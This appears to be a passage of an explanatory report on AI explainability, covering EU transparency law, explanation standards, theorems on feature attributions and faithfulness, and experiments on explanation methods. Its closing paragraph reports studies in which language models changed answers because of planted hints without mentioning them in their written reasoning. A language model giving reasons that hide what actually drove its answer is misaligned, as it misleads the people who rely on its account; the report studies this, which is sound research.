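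For authorities, the provider must prepare technical documentation that shows how a high-risk system complies. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the documentation must also be clear enough for national authorities and notified bodies (which certify products) to assess the system. Annex IV sets the minimum content, including the general logic of the algorithms, the main design choices, the data and the test results. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

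### What applies in December 2026

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The stated reasons were that the supporting standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities. As of December 2026, a provider therefore has no duty under the Act to supply a credit-scoring system with Article 13 instructions or Article 11 documentation.

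The notices in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of generative systems that were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. The regulation gives no extra time to systems launched after 2 August, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes the whole marking duty as postponed.

Although some documentation duties are on hold, Article 53 has required companies since August 2025 to document new general-purpose models, such as large language models, for authorities. Companies have until August 2027 to document models released earlier. The amendment also strengthened the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. For systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or that run inside very large online platforms, the office can order "access to, and explanations relating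 to" the system. It can also order the company to retain data and documents. Such an order would help an investigator if it came before the company replaced the model.

It is uncertain whether Article 86 applies yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date, and the amendment postpones only three sections in another chapter of the Act. However, the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that define them.

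The amended Article 111 is another obstacle because it exempts operators of high-risk systems that reach the market before the high-risk rules start, unless the design changes significantly after that date. Every high-risk system in use in December 2026 reached the market before the rules start. The exemption has a few exceptions, including a 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities, but none gives a refused loan applicant an explanation now. Article 86 therefore appears to have little or no practical effect yet, though the amendment doesn't address the question directly.

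### The GDPR and "the logic involved"

A person refused a loan by software in December 2026 must therefore rely mainly on the GDPR. When a decision is fully automated and has legal or similarly significant effects, the GDPR requires the organisation responsible to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance of the processing and its likely consequences for the person. The organisation must give this information when it obtains the person's data (Articles 13 and 14) and when the person asks for it (Article 15).

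For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) traces the debate to Goodman and Flaxman, who derived such a right from these articles and from the right to contest a decision. Critics replied that the wording was too vague. The only explicit mention of an explanation is in Recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble. It was also unclear whether the explanation was due before or after a decision. An organisation can give only global information about how its system works before a decision, but can also give the reasons for the result afterwards.

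Edwards and Veale raised a different objection, which they called the "illusion of a legal right". If companies only had to provide some explanation, they could keep making poor decisions as long as they explained each one, even if nobody could use the explanation to change the outcome.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: why a formula is not enough

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on a customer's right to an explanation of an automated credit check. A mobile phone operator had refused the customer, identified as CK, a contract costing ten euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet's automated check found CK insufficiently creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to provide meaningful information about the logic of the check, and the agency objected that this was a trade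 secret.

An Austrian court found that the agency had breached the GDPR by giving neither the information nor an adequate reason for withholding it. When CK tried to enforce that ruling, the city authorities in Vienna decided that the agency had already disclosed enough. CK appealed, and a Viennese court asked the Court of Justice what exactly the agency owed. (The phone operator had made the refusal, but in 2023 the Court had ruled, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it draws strongly on it.)

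The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's personal data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would meet this standard. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The Court reasoned that people can't effectively exercise their GDPR rights to express their view and contest an automated decision unless they understand how it was reached.

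The toy loan model shows how information can be complete without being meaningful. The formula 1 − *i* − *l* + 2*il* reproduces every decision, but many applicants couldn't interpret it. The four-row table gives the same rule in a form most people can follow.

The Court also suggested that a national court could accept as adequate an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, such as telling the applicant that the bank would have approved a small loan. However, the Court did not require counterfactual explanations or endorse any technical method.

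The words "actually applied" seem to require the explanation to be faithful. If a language model made up a plausible reason for a refusal, its answer would not explain the procedure the company had used, however clear it was. But a person who receives an explanation usually cannot check it.

The Court ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. An authority may therefore examine the full model while the person receives only an explanation.

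The judgment requires a local explanation with enough global information about the procedure to make it understandable. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a human makes using a system's output. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so a person refused by software alone would still use the GDPR.

### Two ISO/IEC documents

The laws do not specify what counts as relevant information or how to produce an explanation. In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) jointly issued a document on each question.

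ISO/IEC 12792 is a taxonomy, an organised list of information that a company might disclose. Its final draft, which ISO/IEC (2025) circulated for a vote that summer, has four levels:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Context | Labour practices, consumer needs, environmental effects |
| System | Governance, intended and precluded uses, limitations, logging, test procedures |
| Model | Technical characteristics, data used, correctness |
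| Dataset | Origin, biases, preparation, maintenance |

The draft treats a system as transparent when stakeholders receive relevant information about it, and relevance depends on their needs. A customer may want to know whether a system suits their situation, while an auditor checks it against formal requirements. The taxonomy covers global information and process records but has no heading for explanations of single outputs. The toy bank's lending rule would fill only part of the entry for the model. The bank would also have to consider disclosing where its data came from and who was responsible for the rule.

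ISO/IEC TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) gives guidance on choosing explanation methods to meet the objectives of different stakeholders, including developers, users, auditors, regulators and the "AI subject", the person a system's output concerns. It is a technical specification, a format ISO uses for subjects that aren't ready for a full international standard. It covers both global and local explanations but doesn't set a minimum for any group. A company first works out how expert the audience is and how complete and detailed the explanation needs to be, then chooses a form, such as numbers, text or examples, and a suitable method. The methods range from error analysis and post-hoc explanation to interpretable models and models that write out a rationale.

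ISO/IEC TS 6254 defines some terms differently from IEEE 7001. In TS 6254, explainability means that a given human audience, possibly engineers, can understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. IEEE 7001 uses the word only for non-experts. ISO/IEC also changed their earlier definition of transparency, replacing "made available" to stakeholders with "communicated" to them. A bank that published its rules on a page no applicant ever saw might satisfy only the old wording.

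Following either document does not prove compliance with the AI Act. The Act presumes that a system complies if the provider has followed common specifications adopted by the Commission or harmonised standards, which are European standards listed in the EU's Official Journal for that purpose. A European committee worked with ISO on 12792, but that alone doesn't make it a harmonised standard.

### IEEE P2976: a label for explainable systems

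IEEE is also developing P2976, the *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It would set the requirements an AI method or system must meet to be classed as partly or fully explainable. As of its latest authorisation, dated 4 November 2025, it was still a project, not an approved standard. IEEE's *New Standards Committee (NesCom) Recommendations* supported extending the work until the end of 2027.

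The published scope of P2976 doesn't mention audiences or specify whether explanations should be global or local. P2976 thus appears to focus on the system, as computer scientists usually do, while IEEE 7001 focuses on the people who receive the explanation. If IEEE approves P2976 in this form, a company could obtain a favourable label for a system whose explanations its customers can't use, unless the detailed requirements specify who must be able to understand them.

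### Whether law and research mean the same thing

Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer argue that transparency means different things in explanation research and in the AI Act. Researchers treat it as a property of a model and a goal in itself, made necessary by complex models, while in the Act it is a means to other goals, including accountability and the protection of rights. Gyevnar and colleagues call this mismatch the transparency gap and consider it a mistake to read the Act's broad requirements as engineering instructions that a better algorithm could satisfy.

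They distinguish trustworthy systems from accountable ones. A trustworthy system gives users good reason to accept an output, while an accountable one lets people establish who is to blame when an output is wrong. Suppose the toy bank has recorded an applicant's high income as low and refuses a large loan as a result. Shapley values of −0.25 for each feature would correctly describe what the model did with the data it received, but they would not reveal the error unless the bank also showed the applicant the recorded income. A printout of the record would reveal the error, although few researchers would call the printout an explanation of the model.

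The gap also creates practical problems. Some explanation methods are themselves AI systems under the Act's definition, and Gyevnar and colleagues ask who is responsible if a provider attaches an unsuitable explanation tool to a model that works properly. They also note that the Act gives little guidance on how to certify that a system is transparent, and that researchers have paid too little attention to explaining datasets.

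The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide by engineers at a German non-profit, matches explainability techniques to individual clauses of Article 13, including those on interpreting outputs. It makes a reasonable case that the techniques can help a provider comply, but it doesn't refute the argument about the gap, because a technique can supply relevant information without showing that a deployer understands it or can act on it.

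The description of the research is too sweeping. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell designed counterfactual explanations in 2017 partly to help people contest decisions, and in 2025 the Court of Justice suggested very similar information to the court in Vienna. The law has also changed since Gyevnar and colleagues wrote about the proposed AI Act. The final version added a right to an explanation in Article 86, which is much closer to what local methods are designed to provide.

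The gap is therefore narrower than it was in 2023, but researchers and courts still judge explanations by different tests. Researchers often check whether an explanation matches the model. Under the GDPR, as the Court interprets it, the explanation must also enable the person to contest the result. To apply that test, the court in Vienna only had to ask whether CK could understand which data the agency had used and how.

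## Mathematical results: what an explanation can tell its recipient

People who receive an explanation often want to use it for another case. A refused borrower wants to know how to apply next time. A doctor who reads that blood pressure raised a patient's risk score may wonder how treatment would change the score. Both draw conclusions about inputs that the explanation doesn't cover. Several theorems establish when such conclusions are safe, how hard some explanations are to compute, and how short a complete explanation can be.

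### What an attribution shows about changing a feature

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a theorem about all feature attributions that have two properties, completeness and linearity. An attribution is complete if its numbers add up to the gap between the model's output for this input and its average output over the baseline:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

Here *Φ*ⱼ is the number for feature *j*, and *μ* is the baseline. Linearity concerns models that add up separate functions, one per feature. It requires each feature to get the number it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and the usual version of SHAP have both properties, but LIME doesn't.

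Both properties sound desirable, but together they determine the attribution for any additive model of this kind. Each feature's attribution is the value of its function for this person minus the function's average value over the baseline. The slope of the function around the person's own value does not affect the attribution.

Suppose a lender's model gives each applicant an output between 0 and 1 that depends only on income. The applicant earns £50,000, and the baseline is one person who earns £20,000. Two possible models are:

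| Income | Output of model A | Output of model B |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 (baseline) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| £45,000 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| £50,000 (applicant) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| £55,000 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| **Attribution for income** | **+0.20** | **+0.20** |

A pay rise of £5,000 would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B, but the attribution is the same for both models. Conversely, changing a model's output for the baseline person would change the attribution but not the applicant's prospects.

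The general proof works in the same way. Near the applicant, the function can have any shape. Further away, one can add a straight line and choose its slope so that the baseline average produces any desired attribution. The proof requires that part of the baseline lie outside the range of changes in question, and that the possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks do.

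Now take any rule for deciding from the attributions whether a higher income would help. Its specificity is its lowest success rate on models where a higher income helps, and its sensitivity is its lowest success rate on models where it doesn't. The theorem is that

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

The attributions for A and B are identical, so the rule must treat both models alike. If it is right about A 70% of the time, it can be right about B only 30% of the time. A coin toss is right 50% of the time for each, and those rates also add up to 100%. "No better than guessing" therefore describes what a user can be sure of without knowing more about the model. It doesn't mean that attributions are wrong half the time in practice.

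The theorem rules out the common inferences that a positive attribution means raising the feature would raise the output and that an attribution of zero means the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer drug trials that made the second inference, taking Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results. This inference also fails in the toy loan model. If the baseline is a high-income applicant for a small loan, both features of the refused application score zero, although changing either one would reverse the decision.

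The plain gradient, a much simpler method than SHAP or integrated gradients, correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature, because it depends only on the model's behaviour at the input being explained. SHAP and integrated gradients can get this wrong because their results also depend on a baseline. For larger changes, the gradient can fail too.

Failures also occur outside specially constructed models. Bilodeau and colleagues considered a family of simple curves, *ax*<sup>*n*</sup> − *x*, with *a* drawn at random. Under their conditions on the baseline, the attribution at *x* = 1 had the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the curves. Their tests on trained neural networks also suggest that attributions can fail. Linear models are an exception, because their attributions do show how the output responds to changes in the input.

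### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that people first state exactly what they want to know, then run the model on inputs that answer it. To check whether an output depends on a feature, their procedure tries *n* random changes to the feature and reports a dependence if the output ever moves by more than a set amount. It never raises a false alarm about a feature that has no effect. It detects a real effect with probability

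$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

where *δ* is the largest change to the feature, *ε* is the smallest change in output that matters, and *L* is a limit on how fast the output can change. With *L* = 1, a feature change of up to 5% and an output change of 1%, the fraction is 0.4. Five queries then detect a real effect 92% of the time.

Checking combinations of features takes many more queries. For ten features at once, such as ten pixels where a watermark appears on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 queries. The query count grows exponentially with the number of features, so the procedure is practical for a short loan form but not for every pixel of a photograph.

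The theorem about attributions still holds for models with the limit *L*, so querying's advantage comes from choosing the right queries, not from the limit.

### When an explanation narrows the possibilities

Bilodeau and colleagues study one kind of conclusion, about changing features. Günther and colleagues, in the November 2026 version of their paper, examine whether an explanation supports any conclusion at all about other inputs. They start from the set of models that the recipient considers possible. Learning the output rules out every model that would have given a different one. Learning the explanation rules out those that would have come with a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of outputs on other inputs than before. Formally,

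$$\Pr_{S\sim P^n}\bigl(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq \mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

where *S* is a random sample of *n* inputs, and the two sets contain the patterns of outputs that remain possible on that sample with and without the explanation. This is a low bar, since it's enough to rule out one pattern on some samples.

Suppose the applicant refused by the toy loan model knows that it uses only income and loan size, that each has two values, and that all four combinations are equally common. There are then 16 possible lending rules.

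| What the applicant learns | Rules still possible |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 |
| The application was refused | 8 |
| Also a counterfactual: a small loan would have been approved | 4 |
| Or an anchor: neither feature settles the refusal alone | 2 |
| Or the Shapley values: −0.25 for each feature | 1 |

The last row may be surprising, because its two negative values are misleading as advice. No other rule gives this pair of values, though, so a patient applicant could work out the bank's whole rule from them by hand. Few applicants would try, but the definition covers everything a recipient could deduce in principle.

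Real models have infinitely many possible rules, and most explanations then give the recipient little information. If the recipient knows that a model is linear, the gradient and one output determine the entire model, because the gradient is the same everywhere. But if the recipient knows only that the model is very close to a linear one, the gradient at the applicant's position may come from a tiny wiggle. For any finite set of other people, all the outputs that were possible before the explanation are still possible after it, so the explanation rules out nothing about them.

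Although SHAP uses outputs from the whole baseline, an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average output and on its outputs for people who share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A decision tree of unlimited depth can put each person who shares no feature value with the applicant in a tiny branch of their own, with any output, without changing the applicant's SHAP values. A tree at most three splits deep has at most eight leaves, so it can't give every person a separate branch. If the recipient knows about this limit, the SHAP values become informative.

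| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions whose gradient is limited in size and in how fast it changes |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with precision of exactly 100% | – | Trees of any depth |
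| Counterfactual, not proven to be the nearest | Trees of any depth, differentiable functions | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Counterfactual, proven to be the nearest | – | Trees of any depth, differentiable functions |

The two exceptions for unrestricted models arise because the recipient learns the output for a whole region of inputs. A counterfactual gives the output for a region around the application if no closer input would change it, and an anchor with perfect precision also gives the output for a whole region. The usual programs can't guarantee either, because they search for counterfactuals by trial and error and estimate precision from samples.

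Günther and colleagues prove that if one explanation is uninformative for an unrestricted class of models, any finite number of such explanations is too. For anchors, the proof assumes that they don't overlap. A supplier may therefore provide ten thousand SHAP explanations without ruling out anything about how the model treats the next person.

A faithful explanation isn't necessarily informative either. "The application was refused because the model's output was a refusal" is perfectly faithful but gives the applicant no new information. Günther and colleagues treat informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

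Their remedy is to supply a fact about the model's complexity along with the explanation. Suppose a lender reports that an income of £45,000 would have led to approval, with an output 0.1 above the threshold. The lender also guarantees that the output never changes by more than 0.02 per £1,000 of income. The applicant can then work out that any income within less than £5,000 of £45,000 would also lead to approval, if nothing else changes. Without the guarantee, the applicant would know the outcome only for an income of exactly £45,000.

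### Sufficient reasons and the cost of finding them

Even an informative explanation may take too long to compute. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, compare how hard it is to compute local and global explanations that consist of a set of features. A local sufficient reason is a set of features that, if they keep their present values, guarantee the same output whatever values the other features take. A global sufficient reason is a set that does this for every possible input. A local contrastive reason is a set of features whose values one could change to alter the output. For the toy refusal, income and loan size together are a sufficient reason, and each of them alone is a contrastive reason.

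These strict definitions often produce very long lists of features. A strict global sufficient reason, for example, must contain every feature that ever matters. Bassan and colleagues therefore mostly study a looser version, in which the output must stay the same with at least a chosen probability *δ*. The local version applies this threshold to one person, much like an anchor, while the global version applies it to the average over everyone.

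Short lists are easier to read, but "short" can mean two things. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor, and anyone who has both a high income and a small loan. For an applicant with all three, "guarantor" is the smallest sufficient reason. "High income and small loan" is longer but still minimal in a weaker sense, because neither part is sufficient alone. Bassan and colleagues call such reasons subset-minimal.

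Averaging makes the search easier. For example, suppose a bank approves everyone except low-income applicants for large loans, and all four combinations of income and loan size are equally common. The table gives the probability that the decision stays the same when some features are fixed and the others vary.

| Fixed features | Low-income applicant for a small loan | Average over all applicants |
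|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 62.5% |
| Income | 50% | 75% |
| Income and loan size | 100% | 100% |

Fixing one more feature can lower the probability for an individual, as it does here from 75% to 50%, but it can never lower the average across people. That average equals the chance that two random people with the same fixed features get the same output, and dividing people into finer groups can't reduce that chance overall.

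A simple procedure can use this to find a subset-minimal list. It starts with all the features and repeatedly removes the one that matters least, stopping when any further removal would take the average below *δ*. The average can't rise again as more features are removed, so no smaller part of the remaining list would reach *δ*. In the local case, the procedure may stop too early, because removing two features together can succeed even when removing either one alone fails.

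For decision trees with independent features, the global search takes polynomial time, meaning the work grows moderately with the size of the problem. Arenas and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that the local search is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also solve many other problems that have no known fast algorithm. Bassan and colleagues prove the same contrast for neural networks and ensembles of trees when a fixed dataset is used in place of the population. Checking one list against a dataset is quick in either case, but the number of possible lists doubles with every feature.

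Global and local explanations differ even more when the goal is the shortest possible list. If the features are independent, a similar procedure finds a global contrastive reason whose length is within a known factor of the minimum, and this factor grows only with the logarithm of the number of records. For global sufficient reasons, the factor also depends on how strongly the features interact. For local explanations, no fast algorithm can guarantee a list within any fixed factor of the shortest, unless all NP problems can be solved quickly.

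The global version takes less computation partly because it guarantees less. In the example, income alone passes a global threshold of 75%, but a low-income applicant still has a 50% chance of either outcome. Bassan and colleagues show that a majority vote can have an enormous number of subset-minimal global reasons. With 21 yes-or-no features and a suitable threshold, their formula gives 352,716, so two honest auditors could easily report different ones.

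### How short a completely faithful explanation can be

One could avoid the problem of extrapolating from a partial explanation by giving people a complete one. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four conditions can't all hold together:

- The system works in a complex environment.
- It performs well.
- Its explanation is interpretable.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

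They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any accuracy. Since nobody has a precise definition of interpretability, they use length instead, because people can't understand what they don't have time to read. The complexity of the environment is the average length of the shortest computer program that produces the correct output from the input, a quantity known as conditional Kolmogorov complexity. Performance is the probability the system gives to the correct output. For input *x* and correct output *y*, their inequality is

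$$-\log Q(y\mid x)+L|e_x|+2\log\bigl(L|e_x|+1\bigr)\;\ge\; C(y\mid x)+c$$

*Q* is the probability that the system assigns to *y*, so the first term is small for a good system. The explanation has |*e*<sub>*x*</sub>| characters of at most *L* bits each, *C* is the length of the shortest program, and *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on the system.

The proof uses data compression. Anyone with a completely faithful explanation can calculate how likely each output is, and can then encode the correct output using a code that takes fewer bits for likelier outputs. The explanation and the encoded output together form a program that reproduces the output, so they can't be shorter than the shortest such program, apart from the small extra terms. If the shortest program takes 10,000 bits and a good system reduces the encoded output to 2,000, the explanation needs roughly 8,000 bits, or about 1,000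 ordinary characters.

That is less than a page, which shows a limit of the theorem. The shortest program for an output is never much longer than the output itself, because a program can simply contain the output. The inequality therefore can't show that the explanation of one answer must be much longer than the answer, and it gives no useful bound for a single approval or refusal. The bound is stronger for a global explanation, because we can treat thousands of prompts as a single long input, and the same explanation must then account for all the answers.

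The weights and code of a language model are a completely faithful explanation of it but, as with Kimi K3, far too long to read. By Suzuki and Wang's figures, even a small model with seven billion weights of 8 bits each would take about 14 years to read, day and night. The theorem also rules out a faithful explanation that is long but easy to understand because it is repetitive, since a repetitive text has a short equivalent, such as "write 01 a million times".

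The conflict does not arise in simple environments, which is why the toy loan table can be complete, accurate and short. It is hard to tell whether a real task is complex enough for the theorem to matter, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that language is complex enough, since nobody produced good text by computer before large models arrived.

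They conclude that developers of such systems should explain the parts that matter for each application instead of aiming for complete faithfulness, and that rules for AI should assume explanations will always be incomplete. The theorem supports this assumption for large generative systems. But it covers only complete faithfulness, so it doesn't show how much faithfulness developers must give up. A short explanation that is right about 99% of a system's behaviour may or may not be possible.

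### Worst cases and ordinary models

The theorems about attributions cover every model the recipient can't rule out, but a lender has one particular trained model. Training might tend to produce models for which a positive attribution usually does mean that raising the feature helps, but researchers would have to establish this by experiment for particular kinds of models and data. Bilodeau and colleagues looked for such an effect in neural networks trained on eight standard datasets, but SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all their tests.

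Günther and colleagues use an equally strict standard, under which an explanation must rule out possibilities with certainty. A SHAP value could make some models much less likely without excluding any, and a sensible person would still learn something from it. They leave probabilistic arguments like this to future research. Their results cover only tabular data, so they don't directly apply to explanations of language models.

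NP-hardness describes how the work grows in the hardest cases. A program may take only a second to find a short sufficient reason for a particular applicant, and approximate searches, such as those used to find anchors, can be useful. But a supplier can't promise that the search will always finish quickly and return a minimal answer.

### Consequences for users, affected people and certifiers

For users who want to predict what a system will do, the results favour the "what if" function at level 4 of IEEE 7001 over the "why" function at level 3. If the system actually runs its model on the situation a user describes, its "what if" answer is correct for that situation, however complex the model is. A list of attributions may correctly divide the current output among the inputs and still mislead the user about how the output would change if the inputs changed. To predict a whole range of cases,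 a user needs a simple model or a guarantee about how quickly the model's output can change.

A person affected by a decision usually can't run the model, so the organisation must do it for them. The most useful letter to a refused borrower would describe an alternative application that the model approved when the lender tested it, and the range over which the approval holds. This fits the suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. A borrower who suspects that their postcode counted against them could ask the lender to rerun the application with other postcodes, since an attribution of zero wouldn't rule this out. The reruns wouldn't reveal the influence of other features closely related to where they live.

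Certifiers are in a stronger position, because they can demand access to the model and test it thousands of times. They could also require facts that make explanations informative, such as the maximum depth of a tree or a limit on how fast an output can change. Günther and colleagues cite work on neural networks with this kind of limit built in. If a supplier offers a global sufficient reason, a certifier should check how well it holds for each group of people as well as on average. If a supplier claims to have a short and completely faithful explanation of a large language model, the certifier should find out whether it describes the model or a simpler surrogate.

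## Experiments: testing explanations on models and on people

The theorems show that an explanation can mislead, but not how often this happens with ordinary models and readers. Some researchers test this by running explanation methods on trained models and checking whether the results agree with one another or with the model's behaviour. Others show explanations to people and measure what they learn. Tests on people are much rarer. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, found that 56% of explainability papers at leading machine-learning conferences claimed to test faithfulness, while only 11% included a study with people. (They didn't count conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.)

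### Methods that disagree about the same decision

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, began by asking 25 data scientists at US companies what they would count as a disagreement between two feature attributions. All but one said that the sizes of the scores were not comparable, because LIME reports the weights of a fitted sum while SHAP divides up an output. Most looked at which features came top, in what order and with which sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose two methods explain the same refused loan as follows:

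| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late payments (−) | Income (−) |
| 2 | Income (−) | Late payments (−) |
| 3 | Loan size (−) | Loan size (+) |

The six measures give very different impressions of this pair.

| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features that both methods place in the top three | 3 of 3 |
| Sign agreement | Shared features with the same sign | 2 of 3 |
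| Rank agreement | Shared features in the same position | 1 of 3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Shared features with the same position and sign | 0 of 3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 2 of 3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |

The researchers then applied six methods to eight models trained on criminal records, credit applications, news articles and photographs. The methods were LIME, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients and three other gradient-based methods. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants, meaning that the two methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on credit applications, which had 20 features, compared with seven in the COMPAS data. They disagreed even more on news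 articles, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

The results for photographs depended on how finely the researchers divided the image. When LIME and Kernel SHAP scored whole patches, their rank correlation was 0.90. When integrated gradients and a related method called SmoothGrad scored single pixels, it was 0.001.

Of the 25 data scientists, 21 had often encountered such conflicts at work. To see how people resolve them, the researchers ran an online study with graduate students, researchers and engineers (the paper gives the number of participants as both 24 and 25). Each participant compared five pairs of explanations and said which one in each pair they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method,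 or did not know how to decide.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats a conflict as informative only if both methods use the same baseline, the same way of representing missing features and the same altered inputs. Otherwise they measure different things, as SHAP does when the baseline for the toy bank's refusal changes. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement mainly to differences in how methods divide up interactions between features and how they treat correlated features. The toy loan model has a strong interaction, and most real data contain correlations, so we should expect some disagreement.

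A data scientist can still treat a conflict between explanations as a warning. In case studies on credit and weather data, *XALIGN* (2026) compares LIME with two ways of computing SHAP values and suggests looking more closely at cases where the attributions differ in direction or size. It treats agreement as evidence, but not proof, that an explanation is robust. Agreement between the two SHAP variants is weaker evidence than agreement between SHAP and LIME, since both variants estimate Shapley values.

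### Models that agree, with different explanations

Krishna and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the explanation method. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) kept the method fixed, using SHAP to compare different models that gave identical yes-or-no outputs. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, the two models' explanations had a rank correlation below 0.5. In one example, two models rated the same defendant as high-risk, but the main factor was prior convictions for the model built from decision trees and age for the logistic regression.

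The type of model accounted for most of the difference. Tree-based models trained on the same data split agreed almost perfectly, while the correlation between a tree-based model and a linear one was near or below 0.5. Trees can represent interactions between features, while a linear model has to spread the effect of an interaction over separate terms. Rank correlation may exaggerate the practical problem, because reordering unimportant features lowers it as much as reordering important ones.

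These explanations can all be faithful to their respective models. The finding matters most to someone who takes an explanation as a fact about the world, such as a defendant who concludes that age makes people reoffend. It also matters to a bank choosing between two equally accurate models, because the choice determines which reasons it will give its customers.

A supplier can also choose the explanation method that makes its model look best. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three neural networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, such as pneumonia and tuberculosis. They used two methods that draw a heat map of the regions that mattered to the classification, and compared the maps from before and after a final round of training. To rule out changes caused by corrected mistakes, they kept only the 2,430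 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. The table shows the average overlap between the earlier and later maps, where 1 means the highlighted areas are identical.

| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 has the most stable explanations by one method and DenseNet201 by the other. Only these top two networks change places, and ResNet50V2 is last both times, so this is not the complete reversal that Elangovan and Ting call it. Stability is also not always good, since a map should change if the extra training changed what the network uses. Their recommendation still makes sense for certifiers, who should require a supplier to name the method behind any stability claim and to repeat the test with a second method.

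### Sanity checks: does the explanation depend on the model at all?

Agreement between methods would mean little if neither method's results depended on the model. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks for this. In the first, the tester replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and draws the heat map again. This erases what the network learned, so a map that hardly changes can't have been showing it. In the second, the tester trains a network on examples with shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

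Some popular methods failed. According to Elangovan and Ting's summary, Guided Backpropagation worked like an edge detector, tracing the outlines in a photograph regardless of the model's weights or training data. Its maps could look convincing because people would expect a bird classifier to use a bird's outlines. A bank's letter would fail in the same way if it gave every refused applicant the same reason, whatever model the bank used.

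Passing shows only that an explanation responds to the model, not that it describes the model correctly. ROAR, a stricter test from 2019, deletes the features that a method ranks highest, retrains the model and records how far its accuracy falls. Elangovan and Ting report that many popular methods did no better in this test than a random ranking. However, the retrained model is a new model and may learn to use whatever information is left, so ROAR partly measures what the data contain, not just what the original model used.

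Comparing explanations with human judgement cannot replace these checks. In a 2022 benchmark that Elangovan and Ting also cite, seven heat-map methods located signs of disease on chest X-rays much less accurately than radiologists did. The methods may be at fault, but a heat map that correctly showed a network relying on the wrong part of the image would score just as badly.

### What language models leave out of their reasons

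The usual test of a model's explanation of its own answer is to add a known influence and check whether the explanation mentions it. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a user who is usually right favours option B. If the answer changes to B, the hint almost certainly caused the change, and a complete explanation would mention it. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that such hints could change language models' answers without appearing in their written reasoning.

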